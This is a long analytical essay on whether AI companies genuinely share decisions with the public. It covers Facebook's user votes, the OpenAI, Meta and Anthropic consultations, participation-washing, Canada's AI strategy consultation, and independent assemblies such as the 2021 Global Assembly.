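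Meta already works at L4 on a narrow subject. Its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content decisions, makes binding rulings on individual posts, though its broader policy advice is only L1. Ovadya and colleagues point out that the board was never meant to be democratically representative. Meta's forums are meant to be representative, but they only inform the company.

A higher level is not always better, because if a sample is poor or a briefing leaves out the main objections, a binding promise forces the company to carry out a badly made decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask how good the process is, whether the company is able to delegate, and whether the public trusts the arrangement. They distinguish a company's commitment from its ability to bind itself. A chief executive can sincerely promise to obey a panel but have no legal or technical means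 of stopping a successor from ignoring it.

### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009, after users protested against new terms of service, Facebook (now Meta) announced that they could comment on changes to its policies and sometimes vote on them (Facebook, 2009). A vote would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. The company kept control of the timing and rollout of products, so even this unusually generous promise excluded the equivalent of deciding when to release an AI model.

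| Vote | Users | Votes needed to bind | Votes cast | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | 60 million | About 640,000 (0.32%) | About 75% for the new terms | Waived the threshold and accepted the result |
| June 2012 | 845 million | 253.5 million | 342,632 (0.04%) | 87% against the changes | Ignored the result |
| December 2012 | Just over 1 billion | About 300 million | 668,872 (0.07%) | 88% against the changes | Adopted the changes |

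In Facebook's first vote, users chose between two long, similar documents, and working out the differences took about an hour (the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*, 2009). Facebook waived its turnout threshold after voters chose the company's new text. Its general counsel talked about lowering the threshold for future votes, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, which also quotes researchers who called the exercise "democracy theatre". But the threshold was still 30% in June 2012, when nearly 300,000 people voted against new policies and lost (Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored*).

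That November, Facebook proposed ending the votes, along with other policy changes. The Daily Dot reported that more than 20,000 comments triggered a final vote. Facebook emailed more than a billion users about it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. In seven days, 589,141 people voted to keep the existing documents and 79,731 voted for the new ones (ABC News, *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook*, 2012). Schrage confirmed the count on Facebook's behalf, described the vote as advisory because of the low turnout, and announced that the changes would take effect that day (*Our Site Governance Vote*, 2012).

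Facebook told users that the comment trigger encouraged quantity over quality, according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). The complaint was reasonable, since the 20,000 comments that forced the last vote came from at most 0.002% of users. Schrage also credited the comments with some changes, such as clearer wording on how Facebook shared information with its affiliates. The comments therefore had a small effect on the new policies, while more than half a million votes had none.

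A turnout threshold is useful because people who vote on a website's terms are self-selected, and without one a few thousand campaigners could decide for a billion users. But Facebook's 30% threshold was about 450 times the turnout in December 2012, and the company had known since 2009 that fewer than one user in 300 might vote. A company commits itself to almost nothing when it promises to obey a vote only if turnout reaches a level it can expect to miss. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that both the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet (eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*).

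The effect of a threshold also depends on what happens when turnout falls short. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law fails if fewer than half of eligible voters take part, and the law stays in force. At Facebook in 2012, low turnout let the company's policy changes go through, so the 99.9% of users who didn't vote in effect helped the company. If the old policies had been the default, the same votes would have kept them.

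A company that wants a meaningful threshold could avoid the turnout problem by drawing a random sample. If 88% of 1,000 randomly chosen users had opposed the changes, the margin of error would have been about two points, and Facebook could not have dismissed the result as the view of a few activists. The rule could then require support from, say, 60% of the sample, and the organisers could check whether people who declined to take part differed from those who did.

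Someone outside the company should apply the rule. Facebook waived its turnout threshold when it liked the result and enforced it when it didn't, and no outsider could overrule it. Facebook also put its promise in documents it could replace, and Anthropic later replaced its own pledge to pause training.

### What AI companies did with their results

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries, and OpenAI published what they had learned in January 2024. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. A company that bound itself permanently to one week's answers might soon be following a rule that the public no longer supported. Participants in one team's sessions seemed aware of this, and an average of 85% supported a clause requiring regular updates to the policy as AI developed. A company could meet that wish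 by putting an expiry date on each binding decision.

The same team produced guidelines for AI assistants on subjects including vaccine information, and every guideline had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans. So ordinary people can agree on text specific enough to adopt, as L2 requires, even on a divisive subject. But in each session, a small group thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access. Both recruitment problems are reasons to improve the sample before making its answers binding.

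OpenAI said it would form a Collective Alignment team, build a system for feeding public input into its models, and run pilots with the grant teams. It set no deadline and did not say how many decisions the public would influence, so nobody could have said when it had broken its promise. The clearest result came 19 months later, when OpenAI adopted some changes to its Model Spec after the collective alignment exercise. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, says it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

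OpenAI still makes the final decisions on its Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes, but people outside the company have no vote on them, which puts the process at L1.

Even if OpenAI added a rule from the public to the Spec word for word, its models might not follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec or teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The company has published a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. It could add a test for every rule that came from the public and publish the results from before and after the rule was adopted, so that participants could see whether the models follow it.

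Meta credits the metaverse forum with a "direct role" in adding mute assist, an automatic speech-detection tool, to its virtual worlds (Meta). Meta says the 2023 forum on generative AI guided features such as notifications about what the AI was doing, shaped the company's approach to chatbot memory, and helped a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents.

These effects are plausible, but outsiders cannot tell which of them Meta had already planned. Most participants in 2023 wanted chatbots to remember past conversations as long as users knew about it, but Meta sells personalised products and had good reasons to build memory anyway. It would be stronger evidence of the forums' influence if Meta had adopted a recommendation that cost it money. Meta has also not mentioned any proposal that it rejected in its accounts of the forums. It could make its claims about their influence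 testable by leaving a sealed copy of its plans with Stanford's lab before each forum and publishing it afterwards.

After its 2024 forum, Meta promised to reveal more about how it used the results and to update its website throughout the year. The Stanford lab would also hold calls with participants in every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Both are useful because participants are well placed to notice if a company has misunderstood them. But in March 2026, Meta's account of the 2024 forum described the findings as "a helpful perspective" and still named no product or policy that had changed.

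Anthropic's largest decision about Claude's behaviour since its 2023 experiment was to publish a new constitution in January 2026. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public. Consistent with this, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors, and acknowledges Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Neither the author list nor the acknowledgements mention a public consultation.

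Outside reviewers can find mistakes and raise moral objections, but they have no mandate from the people who use Claude or whom it might endanger. Anthropic knew from its 2023 experiment that it could train a model on public principles with almost no loss of performance. According to Ovadya and colleagues, it used one clause from that experiment to train a model that it then deployed. It had not committed to adopting the rest, so it could write the new constitution without consulting the public and without breaking a promise.

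### What stands in the way

Executives might object that they are not free to hand over decisions. Directors are responsible for running the company and owe duties to it and its shareholders, so a promise to obey a public panel looks risky. Ovadya and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection, that a company benefits society most by maximising its profits. They reply that this might be true if the company bore the costs it imposed on others, which usually takes effective government action. Even with such action, no company could bear the cost of human extinction.

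The law gives companies more freedom to make such commitments than the objection suggests. American courts generally let directors make decisions that reduce short-term profits if those decisions could plausibly serve the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the law doesn't give the public a way to enforce commitments these companies make to it.

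Meta's directors have accepted binding rulings from the Oversight Board, but restoring one deleted post costs almost nothing. Cancelling a flagship model could cost billions, so directors would probably insist on an exception for emergencies. The exception should be in writing, and someone outside the company should decide when it applies.

Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing decisions can be in a company's own interest, because new regulation, an antitrust order or a loss of public trust would harm it more, but they give no figures. Investors did not seem alarmed when Facebook ended its votes. AFP reported that the company's shares rose slightly on the day the last vote closed. A single day's price is weak evidence, but it gives other companies little reason to expect investors to punish them for ending similar votes.

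Competition is a more serious obstacle, because a public veto over one company may only move dangerous work to its rivals. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that democratic processes could make a race less intense, partly by signalling that a company means well. No frontier AI company has tested this with a binding commitment, and a rival might use the delay to get ahead. Ovadya and colleagues also respond to the fear that democratic countries would fall behind. They argue that the reason to stay ahead is to protect democratic values, and that consulting the public puts those values into practice. This is a good answer to someone who thinks democracy and AI development are incompatible, but it doesn't address the consequences for a country that did fall behind.

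A company could reduce the risk by promising to follow a public panel's decisions on releases once its three largest competitors accepted the same terms. It would lose nothing while it waited, and the public could see which companies had refused. The condition must be realistic, or the promise would be as empty as Facebook's. Regulators would also have to confirm that the agreement did not break competition law.

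Companies also worry about speed. Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be very slow but think investment in better methods would help. A company at L4 would have settled the trigger in advance. If it also kept a standing panel, the panel would only need time to learn the facts about each new model.

Secrecy makes "adopt or explain" easy to evade. If a company rejects a recommendation for "security reasons", the public cannot tell whether the reason is real. The company could give its full explanation to a few panel members who agreed to keep it confidential. They would tell everyone else whether the reason was among the agreed grounds for rejection, and the company would publish the details once they were no longer dangerous. The rest of the panel would have to trust those members, so the panel should choose them by lottery instead of letting the company pick.

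### Pressure from outside

Companies respond differently when outsiders can impose consequences on them. In October 2026 Meta faced an outcry over new business terms that would let it collect material from the websites of companies that use Facebook. Norwegian news outlets sued, and two lawmakers called on Meta to withdraw the terms. Meta removed the word "train" from the terms, delayed them by three weeks and promised "a full consultation with industry groups and leaders", according to Engadget's *Meta weighs delaying 'alarming' new business terms as backlash grows* (2026). Courts in Oslo and São Paulo then suspended all or part of the terms for the organisations that had sued (The Rio Times' *What Meta’s New Terms Actually Say*).

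Three associations in São Paulo obtained a court order that Meta had to obey, while 589,141 Facebook users could not bind the company by voting. But the publishers were defending existing legal rights, and the orders protected only the parties that went to court. A person who fears extinction has no comparable right to make a court stop a training run.

Frazier's proposed council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would instead rely on the government's buying power, because only companies that used one of the three constitutions the council chose could win federal contracts. A company would not have to promise the public anything in advance, but it could lose its contracts if it broke the council's terms. Under the Democracy Levels, the government, not the company, gives up a decision by letting the council set the standard for what the government buys.

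The constitutions would last two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would check submissions for gaps and serious risks and test how models trained on each constitution performed. If a new capability made a constitution inadequate, the agency could call the council together and suggest amendments. This partly addresses the worry about speed, because specialists would watch the technology while the council still chose the values.

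However, the agency would also help write the council's briefing, along with experts from government and industry. An administration that wanted a particular result could influence the agency, and companies could influence the experts. If the three strongest submissions all came from AI companies, the council might also approve documents that the companies were already using. Requiring at least one of the three to come from outside the industry would help.

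No company would have to take part, but Frazier expects few to give up lucrative federal contracts, and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. The incentive is stronger for companies that get more of their income from federal contracts. He also accepts that companies could offer other models trained to different standards. A company could then sell the model that meets the council's standard only to the government, and most of its users around the world might never encounter the council's choice.

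Governments could use the same buying power to influence decisions that matter more for catastrophic risk. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a democratic process is strongest when a decision substantially affects other people who cannot reasonably opt out, and they give the example of setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. A government could buy only from companies that gave a public panel 30 days' notice of each major release and waited for its answer. The US government, which has just endorsed self-regulation in the White House accord, seems unlikely to ask for this soon. But other governments also buy AI systems, and several together could demand the same terms on behalf of people who have no vote in the United States.

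## Telling real consultation from cover for a decision already taken

A company can gain from a consultation even if it never intends to use the result. Suppose it has already decided to release a model in May. In April it asks 1,000 people in 20 countries what they think of the model, then releases it as planned and announces that it consulted the public. No answer could have stopped the release, but the announcement makes it look as if the public agreed to it. A legislator considering a law on such releases may also conclude that the public has already had its say.

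Critics say that company consultations give decisions an authority they don't have and weaken the pressure for binding rules. A good sample and a fair briefing don't address these complaints, which are about what the participants' answers could have changed.

### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means using the appearance of public participation to make a decision seem more legitimate than it is. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against it because they had seen it in other fields. International development agencies had manufactured the consent of local communities and claimed it as participation. In city planning, meetings with residents often made unjust plans look legitimate. Participation-washing can happen without anyone planning it. When a city requires a participation workshop before it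 approves a project, the workshop can become a performance, and the experts who hold it may ignore what residents ask for.

Sloane and colleagues contrast short consultations with long partnerships that benefit both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises these partnerships as letting communities help decide "if and how" developers should build a model. The companies' exercises have all been consultations about how to build AI, not whether to. Sloane and colleagues also point out that people who supply or label data are doing work for the company that uses it. People who rank a chatbot's answers in a consultation may be doing so too, since companies use such rankings to train models. A company can therefore benefit from an exercise that changes no decision.

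*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) uses "participation-washing" to mean calling something participation when it isn't, doing participation badly, or co-opting participants' voices "to achieve predetermined aims". Only the last involves covering for a decision already taken. The paper's historical example is British rule in Africa in the 1920s, when colonial officials governed through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' participation. The paper supports more participation in AI, and six of its seven authors worked at Google or its laboratory DeepMind. Even so, it concludes that activities convened by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics", and warns that participation could substitute for regulation.

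Claudia Chwalisz, head of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, applied this criticism to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a talk in Brussels. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* lists the three limits she saw in the companies' exercises. The companies set the agenda and often leave out key questions. The public can only advise. The procedures fall short of established democratic standards because organisers work only online, use narrow samples, exclude people who know little about AI and leave the effect of the results unclear. Collective Constitutional AI had most of these faults.

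The procedural faults, such as leaving out people who are offline or requiring participants to have certain knowledge, matter least in judging whether a consultation is cover for a decision already taken. A company could fix both and still run a consultation that couldn't change anything. A vote that could stop a release would not be cover, even if a poor sample made it a bad way to decide.

### Intent and effect

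Chwalisz asked whether exercises commissioned by the companies they are meant to govern can ever be genuine oversight, or whether they are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". That phrase suggests a motive, which outsiders can seldom prove, though organisers sometimes mention legitimacy as a goal. In Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, an organiser of deliberative polls wrote that a planned industry forum on AI agents would help companies "build trust and legitimacy with users". The same organiser also wanted to show companies what users want, and a company can sincerely have both aims.

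People in the same company may also have different aims. A researcher may run a consultation hoping to change a product, and a colleague in public relations may use it a year later to argue against a law. Sloane and colleagues observed that talk of "ethical AI" had become a smokescreen for carrying on as before "despite good intentions". *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that showing AI can improve democratic decisions may "inoculate" the field against the criticism that AI threatens democracy. Large technology companies funded many of the projects that tried to show this, though the researchers on them could have been entirely sincere.

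A consultation can therefore be cover for a decision already taken even if the company acted in good faith. It is more useful to ask whether the public's answers could have changed the decision, and whether being consulted makes people accept decisions they would otherwise oppose. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have run experiments on the second question.

### What being heard does when it changes nothing

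In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards a target that an experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some could give it only afterwards, when it could not change anything, and the rest could not give it at all. Students who spoke afterwards rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand did.

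Being heard can also make people more generous to whoever decides. In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers*, Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska (2017) let some participants state an opinion before another person made a decision that affected them. Participants could then give that person money, and those who had been able to state an opinion gave about 90% more on average, even when the decision went against them. But these decision-makers were impartial, and people may be less forgiving towards an AI company because it profits from its own decisions.

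People can also feel kindly towards a decision-maker and still reject the decision. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments, many of them about imagined policies such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. The experiments varied who made the decision (experts, politicians or voters) and how fairly, for example whether experts let the people affected speak first. People's acceptance depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on the procedure. The paper concludes that democratic governments can gain little acceptance for a policy by improving how they decide it. It also cites survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, in which the procedure made no difference when the issue was important to people.

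If these results apply to AI, a company would have limited power to manipulate people by holding a forum before a release. It could not expect the forum to make someone who fears extinction accept the release. The forum might have more effect on people who have no strong opinion and only want to know whether the company behaved decently.

A company also risks a backlash if people find out that it ignored them. Organisational psychologists call it "pseudo voice" when a manager asks for opinions without intending to consider them. In a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare institution, those with more opportunity to speak generally contributed more ideas, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded what they said. A single survey can't show which caused which. According to the business magazine strategy+business, the researchers warn that employees who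 notice pseudo voice will suspect it again later, even when managers are listening.

However, people may not notice when their input is ignored. On a seven-point scale, the institution's managers rated their own disregard for employees' input at 2.5, while employees rated it at 2.1. Only 14 managers answered, so the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that managers may ignore employees somewhat more than employees realise. Employees see their managers every day, whereas someone who spent one weekend in a company's forum would find it much harder to learn what happened to their answers.

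Most people affected by a frontier AI decision will never take part in a consultation, so the wider public's reaction to one also matters. In a survey experiment in Belgium, published in 2023, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere compared decisions that politicians made in the ordinary way with decisions made after a mini-public had given advice. The mini-public increased political support when the government adopted its recommendations in full, but reduced support when the government did not adopt them. A company that holds a well-publicised assembly and ignores it could therefore be worse off than if it had held none. That gives companies a reason to follow an assembly's advice, but also to ask only questions whose answers they expect to like.

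None of these experiments tested whether a company consultation weakens support for binding rules, so that part of the charge remains a reasonable suspicion. Researchers could test it cheaply by describing a planned AI release to 2,000 people, telling a random half that the company had consulted the public, and asking everyone whether the law should require outside approval. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference of more than about four percentage points. They should repeat the experiment with legislators' staff, who have more influence over laws and may be more likely to hear about company consultations.

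### Refusing to take part: Canada's AI strategy

In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy, and called the process a "sprint". The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, asked 26 questions. Only three were about safety and public trust, according to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026). The others covered subjects such as research, investment and faster adoption. In an August 2025 Leger poll, 85% of respondents wanted governments to regulate AI tools.

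More than 160 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to the ministers, published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*). They asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative expert task force and rewrite the survey, which they thought used leading language. They noted that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already said he would move away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm. Experts among them had taken part in good faith in an earlier consultation on an AI bill and found it similarly flawed. This time the signatories refused to respond, calling the process a "facade for manufacturing consent" and saying they would not validate an outcome that the government seemed to have decided already.

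The government kept the public deadline, but the law professor Teresa Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that it did not publish the task force's reports until early February. So it could probably have given the public several more weeks without delaying the strategy much. Scassa adds that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small organisations and people with heavy workloads.

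In January 2026 the critics opened a rival People's Consultation on AI. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* invited people to say "whether–and how" Canada should adopt and govern the technology. The organisers suggested questions but let participants write about anything they thought important. Some groups held local discussions and sent in the results. On 30 March the lawyer Cynthia Khoo sent all the submissions to the prime minister, the responsible ministers and several parliamentary committees. Marita (2026), a member of one of the groups, forwarded Khoo's covering letter to a mailing list. In it, Khoo wrote that the submitted views were missing from the official consultation partly because of the protest and partly because people lacked the capacity to respond in time. By then the open letter had 275 signatories.

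The government claimed success despite the boycott. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 respondents, the most in the department's history, and presents the consultation as a way to give citizens "a meaningful voice". The respondents gave about 64,600 answers to the 26 questions, an average of only about 2,500 per question. The department used language models to sort the answers into themes, and people checked the results. But the summary does not show how many respondents held each view, as BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out.

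Scassa found calls for "meaningful regulation", strict liability and penalties throughout the summary. But its conclusions mention only clearer, more streamlined rules and a general consensus on measures such as certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy. She calls this a "rather convenient consensus" around the direction the government was probably taking anyway. The summary also leaves out the boycott.

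Refusing to take part makes sense if organisers will use every answer as evidence of public support, because the only way to withhold support is then not to answer. Birhane and colleagues regard refusal as a form of participation, and describe how Māori speakers who had recorded 300 hours of their language kept the recordings from companies. But the companies wanted those recordings and could not easily replace them, whereas the Canadian government could do without the critics' answers, and their absence probably made the official results look more favourable.

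The rival consultation reduced that harm because it put the missing views on record about two months before the government launched its strategy on 4 June. It is unclear whether they influenced the strategy. The government's next AI consultation lasted two months and covered subjects on which the critics were stronger, including how to track serious incidents, according to ISED's *Government of Canada launches public consultation on AI transparency* (2026). The protest may have contributed to the longer timetable, but nothing the government has published shows that it did.

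Critics of an AI company could copy the Canadians, though ordinary participants would have little leverage because the organisers could replace them. The independent experts who vet the company's briefing and answer participants' questions would have much more, and could agree to help only if the company first said which decision was still open.

### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the companies' exercises can say that early attempts develop methods for later use, and Chwalisz agrees, calling the exercises "building blocks". Collective Constitutional AI, for example, showed that it is technically possible to train a model on the public's principles. It would have been unreasonable to demand a binding result from the first experiment of its kind. But this defence weakens with each new pilot a company runs. Meta held its first forum in 2022 and should by now be able to name a decision it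 would open to the public once the method is good enough.

Another reply is that even a weak consultation leaves a public record that can embarrass whoever ran it. The Canadian case supports this. ISED published the raw answers and the task force's reports, so the law professor Michael Geist could run the reports through two language models. His results differed from the department's, and he argued that it had softened the findings to suggest a false consensus. Scassa, who describes his analysis, credits the government's openness with making it possible.

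However, a record can embarrass a company only about subjects the consultation covered. Journalists can quote how many of Meta's participants opposed the secret use of their conversations, because Meta asked about it, but they have no such figure to quote when a company releases a model it considers dangerous.

Finally, a company may argue that without its consultation the public would have no input at all. Landemore thinks that, at present, the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to facilitate a global deliberation. If no government is going to act, advice that the company may ignore is better than none. Critics reply that such consultations make governments less likely to act, in which case the choice is between weak influence now and a binding law later. Nobody has good evidence on whether consultations have this effect. A company that wanted to reduce the risk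 of delaying legislation could state with each set of results that they are no substitute for it, and could support a specific bill that would limit the company's own power.

### Five tests, applied to the companies

Readers can judge a consultation without guessing at anyone's motives. Dated plans and release schedules would help show whether the decision was still open. Readers can also check whether the company stated, before the fieldwork, which result would change its decision. If the company can't think of such a result, it isn't really consulting. The result also has to be achievable. Facebook named one for its user votes, but set a turnout requirement that was far too high to meet.

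It also matters who could add options or reject them all, because a company can open a decision to consultation and still offer only choices it likes. If the company has promised to reply, people can see when it fails to. Lastly, readers can check whether the company published unwelcome results, including proposals it rejected. The table leaves out OpenAI's grants programme, which paid teams to design consultations.

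| Exercise | Was a decision open? | Which result would have changed it? | Who could add options? | Was a reply promised? | Were unwelcome results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, metaverse, 2022 | Unclear | None named | Organisers | Yes, with any actions explained | Results published, but no list of rejected proposals |
| OpenAI, vote on AI risks, 2023 | No specific decision | None named | Participants, subject to moderation | Yes | Yes, including demands for regulation |
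| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Yes for a test model, with no commitment for products | Enough support put a principle into the test model | Participants, subject to moderation | None known | Yes, including the test model's lower harmlessness score |
| Meta, chatbots, 2023 | Unclear | None named | Organisers | None known | Yes, including opposition to secret use of conversations |
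| Meta, AI agents, 2024 | Unclear | None named | Organisers | Only afterwards | Results published, but no list of rejected proposals |
| OpenAI, collective alignment, 2025 | Yes, the wording of the Model Spec | None named | Participants could add criteria but not subjects | None known | Yes, including proposals OpenAI rejected |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Unclear | None named | Organisers | None known | Summary published, without the number who changed their minds |
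| Anthropic, Public Record, 2025 | No specific decision | None named | Anthropic | None known | Yes, including support for slowing down |
| Anthropic, interviews with Claude users, 2025 | No specific decision | None named | Users, in their own words | None known | Yes, including fears about AI |

No company named in advance a result that would change a product it sold. This is the most serious failure in the table and the easiest to correct, since a company could say in one sentence what it would do if, for example, two-thirds of participants objected.

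The companies did better at publishing results, which makes deliberate deception less likely. In 2025, OpenAI reported that it had turned down popular proposals, which a company that wanted only cover would have little reason to do. That exercise is also the best evidence that consultation was more than cover, because the Model Spec was open to change and OpenAI did change it, though only in ways its staff approved. It is unclear from the evidence whether Meta's forums were cover.

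Anthropic's survey and interviews would become cover only if the company later cited them as public approval for something it had never asked people about. The same applies to the other exercises, and readers can test for this by comparing what a company claims with what it asked people. OpenAI's claim that collective alignment helps to keep humanity in control of AI fails this test, because ranking chatbot answers could not have affected whether OpenAI trained or released a more dangerous model.

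## Holding the consultation outside the company

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different species. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared a plague, and scientists argued in public for and against the plan. The city set up a review board of residents, including a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, and the city council asked researchers to hold off on the riskier experiments while the board met. After months of hearings, the board recommended safeguards close to those that scientists had already proposed for themselves, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). The council made safeguards law in 1977.

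Because the city convened the board, the residents could consider whether the work should go ahead at all, and the council could enforce the result. If Harvard had convened it, the university could have limited the residents to details such as the building's ventilation and ignored their answer. A consultation on frontier AI would gain the same independence if someone other than the company convened it, but it would have power over the company only if the convener had legal authority, as Cambridge had over Harvard.

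### What an outside convener gains and loses

An outside convener's main advantage is control of the agenda. Without needing anyone's permission, it can ask whether a company should train a more dangerous model, offer "do not do this" as an answer, invite experts the company would have avoided, and publish results that embarrass the company.

However, the company has most of the information. It knows what it plans to train, when it will start and how its unreleased models behave. An outside convener has to rely on what the company publishes, sometimes many months late, so participants could spend weeks discussing a model whose successor is already in training.

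An outside consultation may also have less influence on the company's staff. Staff who sit through a discussion of their own product will probably remember it, but they have less reason to read an outsiders' report on the product. A convener could reduce both problems by asking the company to promise, before work begins, to supply specified facts, correct errors in the briefing and respond to the results in writing. If the company refused, the convener could say so publicly.

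Americans have already held several consultations on AI outside the companies. Rose mentions a civic assembly in Snohomish, panels in Utah, and Engaged California, a programme run by the state government. California's government is an especially useful convener because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the state and it can pass laws that bind them. But Californians make up only about 0.5% of the world's population.

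### The Global Assembly of 2021

The first global citizens' assembly met online in 2021 to discuss climate change. That June, its organisers chose 100 points on the globe by lottery, using a NASA database of population density, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. Densely populated places were more likely to be chosen, so India and China, each with about 18% of the world's people, would on average get about 18 points each.

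*A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023) describes how the organisers then found a local organisation near each point to act as a "community host". Hosts knocked on doors and approached people in the street to build a pool of candidates. The organisers chose members from this pool so that the group resembled the world's population in age, gender, education and views on climate change.

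This method reached people whom an online panel would miss, including some who could not read. Hosts provided computers, internet connections and transport. They also translated the learning materials and interpreted during video calls so members could take part in their first language. Most discussions took place in groups of four to six members, each with a facilitator and a notetaker, according to the evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*.

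The members spent 68 hours together between 7 October and 18 December, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. Of the 100 who started, 98 finished, which is impressive for an exercise of this length, especially as some members lived in war zones or high-crime areas.

Mellier and Wilson, who helped to organise the Global Assembly, give no total cost, but the assembly needed a lot of labour. Its facilitation guide mentions a team of more than 50 people. If every member had needed an interpreter throughout, the hosts would have interpreted for 6,800 hours. The organisers hope to draw 1,000 points in future, which would take ten times as much interpreting unless software did some of it.

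The assembly was independent of governments, but an expert committee chose the question its members considered, which was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". This question was reasonable because nobody was proposing to create climate change. The equivalent question about AI, how humanity can develop it fairly and safely, would leave out whether companies should develop more dangerous systems.

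### What the Global Assembly changed

The organisers hoped for a breakthrough in the international climate negotiations, according to *Global Assembly demands climate action*, an article on a German website about citizens' assemblies. The UN Secretary-General endorsed the project, and members presented their declaration at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow on 1 November. But the members kept working until 18 December, five weeks after the conference ended, so the negotiators cannot have had the final text.

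Mellier and Wilson think it fair to assume that the assembly had limited influence on institutions. It had few links to the negotiations and received little media attention. They report more effect on its members. The share who felt they had a great deal of influence over the crisis rose by 17.6 percentage points, and the share who said they understood other people's perspectives very well rose from 28% to 60%. These figures are self-reported, and Mellier and Wilson do not compare them with a control group. Members also became more pessimistic after watching the conference, probably because its final agreement disappointed them.

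Curato and colleagues note that some members thought their task was to learn rather than to deliberate, and that using English as the common language between groups put people who spoke other languages at a disadvantage. Although the members came from very different backgrounds, the proceedings included few serious challenges to mainstream ideas about sustainability. An assembly on AI could have the same weakness if its briefing came mainly from people who took the technology's development for granted.

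The evaluation's lead author, Nicole Curato, had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, lists her research centre at the University of Canberra among the founding partners. These ties make the evaluators' criticisms more convincing than their praise. According to People Powered's *Evaluation of the Global Assembly*, they also called for stronger links to policymaking and clearer paths from recommendations to decisions.

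### Landemore's three tiers

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang made an early case for governing AI with the help of citizens chosen by lottery. In August 2026, Landemore wrote that she would still prefer face-to-face assemblies in as many countries as possible, ending in a global one. She doubts there is time for this, so her plan starts with what companies could do immediately.

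The plan has three tiers. In the first, companies would use chatbots to ask people what they want from AI and who should govern it, and language models would turn the answers into a draft constitution. In the second, AI facilitators would lead an online deliberation. The third would consist of local and national assemblies and referendums, ending in a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

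Only the third tier would be clearly independent of the companies. The first would depend on their platforms and models, and its participants would all be chatbot users. Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that a process started by companies does not end up belonging to them. But by then people might have been discussing the companies' draft for years, and anything missing from it would be easier to overlook.

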